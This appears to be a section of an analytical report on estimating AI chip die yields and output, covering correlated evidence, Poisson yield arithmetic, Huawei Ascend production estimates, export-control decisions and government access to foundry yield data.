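When the errors in two reports have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the reports are worth 1.05 independent ones. No number of reports can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low". Even experts who answer separately tend to make similar errors, and the average correlation between experts in Cooke's panels was 0.39. At that level, ten experts are worth 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth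 less than 2.6. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that, for this reason, consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, but that agreement varies a lot between fields.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) shows how hard it is to keep evidence separate. It estimates how many AI chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains gave a median of 530,000, and evidence about sales inside China gave 700,000. Epoch combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is narrower than the range from either set of evidence alone, but Epoch says some of the same chips probably appear in both sets, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

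Epoch AI also compares its result with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and one from the publication ChinaTalk. The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent confirmations, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch based much of its resale model on the CNAS method.

One remedy is to model the shared error directly. When Epoch split 2025 into three periods, it gave all three a common random error, because separate errors would have partly cancelled out and made the range for the year too narrow. An outsider studying Tarn could likewise use one random error for the 20% quarterly improvement, which affects both the test-chip and core-count signals.

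### From phone chips to AI chips

Under the Poisson model, ln Y = −A·D0, so a small error in D0 changes the yield as follows:

d(ln Y) = −A·d(D0)

An error in the estimated defect density, D0, affects the yield estimate more for larger dies. If the true D0 is 0.05 defects per cm² higher than the estimate, a 1 cm² die yields about 5% fewer good chips than expected, and an 8 cm² die yields about a third fewer.

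Tarn's range of 0.16 to 0.42 therefore means a yield of 66% to 85% for the phone processor, before any losses to speed and power limits. For an 8 cm² AI chip, it means 3% to 28%. At the central estimate of 0.26, the AI chip yields 12% under the Poisson model and 18% under Murphy's.

Suppose better evidence later narrows the range to between 0.10 and 0.20. The phone processor would then yield 82% to 90%, which is precise enough for most purposes. A company ordering a fixed number of good chips would need only about 10% more wafers at the low yield than at the high one. The AI chip would yield 20% to 45%, so the company would need 2.2 times as many wafers at the low yield. To plan for the AI chip as precisely as for the phone chip, the outsider would need a range one-eighth as wide, such as 0.140 to 0.1525, which is far narrower than any of the outside methods can provide.

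The same arithmetic makes evidence from large dies especially valuable. A reliable report that an 8 cm² die yields 30% to 40% would put D0 between 0.11 and 0.15. A report that a phone chip yields 80% to 90% also spans ten percentage points, but it would only put D0 between 0.11 and 0.22.

### Adding speed and power limits

The target counts only dies that meet the speed and power limits, so the last step is to multiply by the parametric yield, which needs its own range. Suppose the outsider thinks 75% to 96% of Tarn's working dies meet the limits, with a median of 85%, and that the AI chip has similar losses.

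| | 1 cm² phone processor | 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Random defects only | 77% (66–85%) | 12% (3–28%) |
| With speed and power limits | 65% (53–77%) | 11% (3–24%) |

Uncertainty about speed and power matters about as much as uncertainty about defects for the phone processor, but it hardly matters for the AI chip because the uncertainty about defects is so much larger. An outsider with time to investigate only one source of uncertainty should look into speed and power for the phone chip and defects for the AI chip.

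The second row assumes that the two errors are independent, but they aren't quite, because the outsider already used the 85% figure to convert the newspaper's 55% into a defect density. If only 75% of working dies meet the limits, the newspaper's figure implies a D0 of 0.31 instead of 0.44. For the phone processor, the two changes partly cancel, but for the AI chip the lower D0 has a much larger effect.

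A Monte Carlo simulation can handle such links. It picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the yield, and repeats this thousands of times. In each run, it can use the same random parametric yield in both places where the figure matters. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how many wafers AI chips consume. It says it has to estimate die yield, among other inputs, because companies don't disclose them, and that die yields on advanced processes are typically 50% to 85%. It enters a low, a median and a high value for both die yield and packaging yield, and takes its 90% ranges from 10,000 random draws.

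### Are the weights just opinions?

Every range in the Tarn example is a judgement, and someone who wanted a particular answer could choose weights that produce it. Published methods don't remove this problem. Clemen and Winkler (1999) conclude in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* that no single way of combining opinions is best in all circumstances. Epoch AI also used judgement when it gave more weight to its evidence about smuggled chips leaving legal supply chains.

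An outsider can at least show how much the weights matter. Doubling the newspaper's σ to 1.2 lowers the combined estimate from 0.26 to 0.23, and halving it to 0.3 raises the estimate to 0.32. Both values are well inside the original range, so a reader who would weight the newspaper differently can still use the result.

Past accuracy can also replace some of the judgement. *Expert Elicitation* describes the classical model, in which experts also answer test questions with known answers, and their scores determine their weights. Cooke reports that, in a set of 49 panels, combining the experts' ranges with equal weights gave an average error of 3.8 times the true value, while weighting them by performance reduced it to 2.2. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave an error of more than 1,400 times the true value, because of a few enormous misses. This is a good reason to ask analysts for a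 range as well as a single percentage. Test questions about yield are hard to find, though, because foundries publish so few yield figures.

The best reply to the objection is that anyone can score a range later, provided the outsider recorded it, with the date, die and test, before the answer came out. One common rule for a 90% range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which it missed, so lower scores are better. Suppose Tarn eventually discloses that D0 was 0.20 in July. Measured in logarithms, the range without double counting, 0.16 to 0.42, scores 0.97. The range that counted the newspaper figure six times, 0.25 to 0.48, scores 5.1. The range that counted it twice scores 0.87, slightly better than the range without double counting, because it was narrower and happened to contain the answer.

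A few good scores can be luck. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a one in six chance of getting five out of five right.

Estimates can be scored when a company later discloses the real figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 AI chips, basing this mainly on two large data centres. Amazon disclosed 1.4 million the next month, so the estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure. Epoch AI cut its estimate in March and recorded the change in a public log. Its later model based on the data centres gives a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. That range includes the disclosed figure, but it shouldn't count as a success because Epoch AI published it after the disclosure.

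Epoch did better with Nvidia, which publishes much more about its revenue. Epoch's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips sold outside China by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. For the older Hopper generation, the model gave 4.3 million and Nvidia disclosed 4 million. The Hopper disclosure can't test the model, however, because Epoch had already adjusted the model to fit it. When Epoch fixed a bug that had made its estimate too low, the Hopper total rose above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back almost to where it had been.

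## How much can governments rely on yield estimates for AI chip output?

Governments care about yields mainly because they want to know how many AI chips a country can make. The United States restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and subsidises chip factories at home, and both policies rest partly on estimates of output. Estimating output requires a yield figure and other numbers that outsiders often know even less well.

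### From wafers to finished chips

The number of finished chips is:

Output = wafers × gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per product

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives most of the inputs for estimating output of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025. The chip joins two dies of 666 mm² each, and about 80 dies fit on a wafer. Sources told CSIS that 20% of the dies SMIC made were fully functional and that 75% of the assembled chips survived packaging. At those rates, a wafer supplies 80 × 0.20 × 0.75 / 2 = 6 finished chips.

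SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7nm process and hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. Outsiders didn't know how many of those wafers carried Ascend dies, because SMIC uses the same process for Huawei's phone processors and other customers' chips.

The table starts from a central estimate of 648,000 chips a year and changes one input at a time. The range for die yield runs from CSIS's 20% to the 40% that the Financial Times reported in February 2025. The ranges for allocation and packaging are assumptions.

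| Input | Low, central, high | Chips per year | Share of the total range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 20,000, 30,000, 50,000 | 432,000–1,080,000 | 28% |
| Share of wafers used for Ascend | 10%, 20%, 40% | 324,000–1,296,000 | 42% |
| Die yield | 20%, 30%, 40% | 432,000–864,000 | 21% |
| Packaging yield | 65%, 75%, 85% | 562,000–734,000 | 8% |
| All four together | | 125,000–3,264,000 | |

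The last column compares the logarithms of the ratios between high and low values. Wafer capacity and allocation account for about 70% of the spread, and the two yields for about 30%.

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If each range is a 90% range and the errors are independent, the combined range is about 260,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of 6.2. Knowing the exact die yield would reduce that factor only to 5.4, while knowing the exact number of Ascend wafers would reduce it to 2.1.

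The errors may not be independent, though. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that SMIC gave Ascend a small share of its wafers because such large dies yielded poorly and phone processors made better business sense. In that case, a low yield reduces both the number of wafers Ascend gets and the number of working chips from each wafer. But the Chinese government can override SMIC's commercial choices. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first.

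The equation also leaves out memory. Each 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor dies and feed them data. If Huawei has too few stacks, a better die yield only gives it more dies it can't use. Patel and colleagues considered memory the real limit on Huawei's production.

### How many AI chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). He also warned Congress against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

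Kessler gave no yield or wafer count, and outsiders can't work out either from his total of 200,000 chips. At CSIS's figure of six chips per wafer, that total would take about 33,000 wafers, or 14% of what SMIC could make in a year at 20,000 wafers a month. At a 40% die yield it would take 7%, which is also plausible.

Other estimates were mostly much higher. The Japanese bank Mizuho expected more than 700,000 Ascend chips and put SMIC's yields at about 30%, according to Wccftech's *Mizuho*. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), which relied on Wccftech, presented the 30% as the yield of the 910C specifically. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They described the yields they used as conservative.

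In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That December, McGuire, a former US official who had helped design the chip controls, used 400,000 as a middle case for 2025 and 800,000 as an aggressive one in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Nvidia gave the US government a report that put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

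| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Die yield |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025 | Over 700,000 | About 30% |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | "Conservative" |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | Not given |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 1 million | Had no model of its own |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | Not needed; assumed a number of chips |
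| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Not given |

The high estimates aren't independent of each other. Nvidia's report took its numbers from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several banks. Epoch AI and Patel et al. both start from a stockpile of 13 million memory stacks.

McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage, but the firm's September article gives 805,000 for that year. The article does give a figure of 250,000 to 300,000, but for the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. McGuire may have used a different SemiAnalysis estimate or mixed up the years.

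The two yields for SMIC's Ascend dies, 20% and 40%, may reflect different standards for a working die. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times' sources counted dies that worked at reduced performance. CSIS also put the yield of SMIC's phone processors at 50% to 70%, which allows a rough check. If a 137 mm² phone processor yields 70%, the Ascend die should yield 18% under the Poisson model or 22% under Murphy's. The 20% figure is therefore consistent with the top of the phone range, but 40% is too high unless it includes weaker dies.

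### What later evidence showed

SMIC's yield mattered less than these estimates suggest, because TSMC had made many of the dies. Huawei obtained them through shell companies, in violation of US export controls. CSIS estimated that Huawei got more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million. At a packaging yield of 75%, 2.9 million dies are enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs, even if SMIC makes none. According to the House Select Committee on China, TechInsights opened a 910C in October 2025 and found that its main parts came from TSMC, Samsung and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix.

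Kessler may have been counting only chips made from new Chinese dies. If so, 200,000 could have been a reasonable estimate of what SMIC could supply, but it was a poor guide to how many AI chips Huawei could sell.

Huawei's revenue also suggests that its total output was higher. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion. With 200,000 chips, the average would be $37,500 each, close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip. The average would be about $19,000 with 400,000 chips and about $9,400 with 800,000. Either seems possible, because Huawei sold a mix of models and may have included whole systems in its revenue.

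The forecasts for 2026 went wrong for reasons unrelated to yield. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall below 1 million chips unless it found more foreign memory, but Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. About 240,000 of those chips use Chinese-made HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted. But Huawei also designed a version of its new Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of them. Most of the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Even so, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

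Designers can also work around a low yield by making dies smaller. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 666 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. Under the Poisson model, a 20% yield on the old die implies 0.24 defects per cm². At that density, the smaller die would yield 38%, and each wafer would supply about 54 good dies instead of 16. The real gain is unknown because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which may have more defects.

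TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips* predicted that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips, because their dies are much larger than a phone processor's. Yet one version of the 950 was in mass production by early 2026. TechInsights may still have been right about the yield, since it acknowledged that China might keep making such chips even if they weren't commercially successful.

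### From 200,000 to "a few million"

In December 2025, six months after Kessler's testimony, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. One reason was that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had also reportedly concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compares this with the reported plan for 600,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes only 430,000 910Cs.

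The officials' number may have described what SMIC's factories could produce in theory. CSIS had calculated that 50,000 wafers a month would provide enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month, or 3.6 million a year after packaging losses. The calculation assumes SMIC makes nothing else on its 7nm process, which CSIS considered unlikely. Someone who quoted the annual figure without that assumption would have overestimated Huawei's output several times over.

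The two official figures don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different years, but the low one supported the argument that export controls were working, and the high one supported relaxing them. Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China, had used its own high estimates to argue that Huawei would soon be able to satisfy global demand. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis that Nvidia cited, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress.

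Outsiders couldn't check the officials' reasoning because the administration didn't publish the wafer counts, yields or memory supply figures behind it. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

### Which decisions can tolerate the error?

Some conclusions hold across the whole plausible range. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates that US firms would make at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. If Chinese output were twice what those estimates assume, the ratios would still be at least 10 and 25. McGuire doubled the estimate of Huawei's output for every year and still found that it would provide only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

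Even the highest value in the sensitivity table, 3.3 million 910Cs, would equal the computing power of about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. A government doesn't need a better yield estimate to tell whether China needs foreign chips to come close to US computing power.

An export ceiling, by contrast, can depend heavily on the estimate of Chinese output. Suppose the US government wants China's supply of new AI chips in 2026 to stay below 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and counts only Huawei's output and legal imports. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000, which would set the export ceiling at 620,000. If Huawei actually makes half that many, the ceiling should be 1.06 million. If it makes twice as many, its output alone exceeds the 1.5 million limit and the ceiling should be zero.

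| Decision | What the government needs to know | Are outside estimates good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether China can match US output without imports | Output within a factor of about ten | Yes |
| Whether to restrict memory or chipmaking tools first | Which input runs out first | Probably, but Huawei can redesign its chips |
| How many foreign chips to allow under a fixed limit | Output within much less than a factor of two | No |
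| Whether a subsidised fab can supply enough large AI chips | The yield of that die, or of a similar one | No |

The licensing decision itself can matter more than any error in the yield estimate. The rule implementing the H200 decision could allow up to 1 million chips into China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so those exports would provide more computing power than Epoch AI estimates for all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip planned for China. It estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if it allowed B30A sales.

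### What could the US government learn about Intel?

Governments can get better data from companies they subsidise. The CHIPS Act of 2022 funded chip factories in the United States, and the Commerce Department asked applicants for financial forecasts that included expected yields. In November 2024 the department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, which it planned to pay in stages as Intel reached agreed milestones. Officials reviewing a payment could ask how the results compared with the forecast.

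Officials learn less from a milestone than from a yield curve. If a payment requires a yield of 60% and Intel receives it, officials know the yield passed 60% on the agreed test, but it could be 61% or 85%. If the milestone is only a finished building or a first production wafer, they learn almost nothing about yield. The public learns even less, because the detailed terms are confidential.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to convert $5.7 billion of unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a related defence programme into a stake of about 10% in Intel. This made it one of Intel's largest shareholders, but Intel's announcement described it as a passive owner with no board seat and no information rights. The two sides also removed the grant agreement's project milestones, which had given the government a formal reason to ask about Intel's progress. The government could still learn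 something as a customer, since the Defense Department had paid for test chips on 18A.

Public claims about 18A's yield seem to have played only a small part in the debate. Reuters' story about Panther Lake earlier that month had added to doubts about whether Intel could win customers. But the administration defended the stake mainly on grounds of national security and American manufacturing, and critics mostly objected to the government owning part of a private company. Someone who wants an American company to make advanced chips at almost any cost could support the deal whether the yield was Reuters' 10% or KeyBanc's 55%. The yield matters much more to a government that wants to know how many large AI chips its money will buy.

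### Better data and its costs

For factories at home or in friendly countries, confidential reporting would be the most direct source. A foundry could tell officials how many wafers it started, how many good dies it shipped for each product, and how large those dies were. The government would need auditors who could check the wafer maps and notice if a company had changed its test.

Such people are scarce but not very expensive by government standards. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) asks Congress for $11.7 million to add 38 positions, including engineers and technical experts. That is about $308,000 per position, so a team of ten would cost roughly $3 million a year. Kessler wanted these experts to support export enforcement, so a yield team would compete with that work. He described BIS enforcement officials as overburdened and asked to raise their budget from $122 million to $301 million.

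Reporting rules can't reach SMIC or Huawei, so officials need other evidence for China. Customs records and equipment makers' sales can show the most a factory could produce, but only if officials count every kind of tool. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough lithography machines in late 2024 for 85,000 wafers a month at two sites, and planned to split production evenly between them. Counting only those machines would have suggested about 42,500 wafers a month at the site that makes 7nm chips, but the real figure was 20,000 because SMIC lacked other tools.

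Tools can also move after they clear customs. CSIS reports that two Chinese companies bought restricted equipment after promising to use it for older kinds of chips, then sold it to SMIC. Customs records would have placed those machines in the wrong factory.

Memory shipments may be a better guide to AI chip output than tool sales when memory limits production. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks in the month between the announcement of US memory controls and their enforcement, enough for nearly 900,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Smuggled memory is harder to count. Epoch AI estimates it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative.

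Buying chips is cheap, and examining them can reveal a lot. TechInsights' examination of the 910C, for example, showed that officials couldn't treat every 910C as proof of what Chinese factories could do. Purchased chips could also help to estimate output if Huawei numbers them in order, because a large enough sample would show roughly how high the numbers go. Huawei could prevent this by numbering the chips randomly.

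Some governments could go further and force companies to disclose their yields. The strongest objection is that the data could reach competitors, as the South Korean scientist Hwang Cheol-seong feared in 2023. His argument became stronger when the US government bought part of Intel, because TSMC and Samsung would now be disclosing their yields to a shareholder in their rival. Foreign companies might respond by building their next factories elsewhere. A company that expects to lose a subsidy if its yield is low could also choose an easier test to raise the reported figure.

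Officials can avoid some of these problems by requesting only the number of wafers and finished chips, which they need to estimate output. They don't need the defect density of each process or the reasons dies failed. An independent auditor could collect the numbers and give the government only a total for each type of chip. A rival could learn much less from such totals, although anyone who also knew the number of wafers, the die size and the packaging losses could still calculate the yield.
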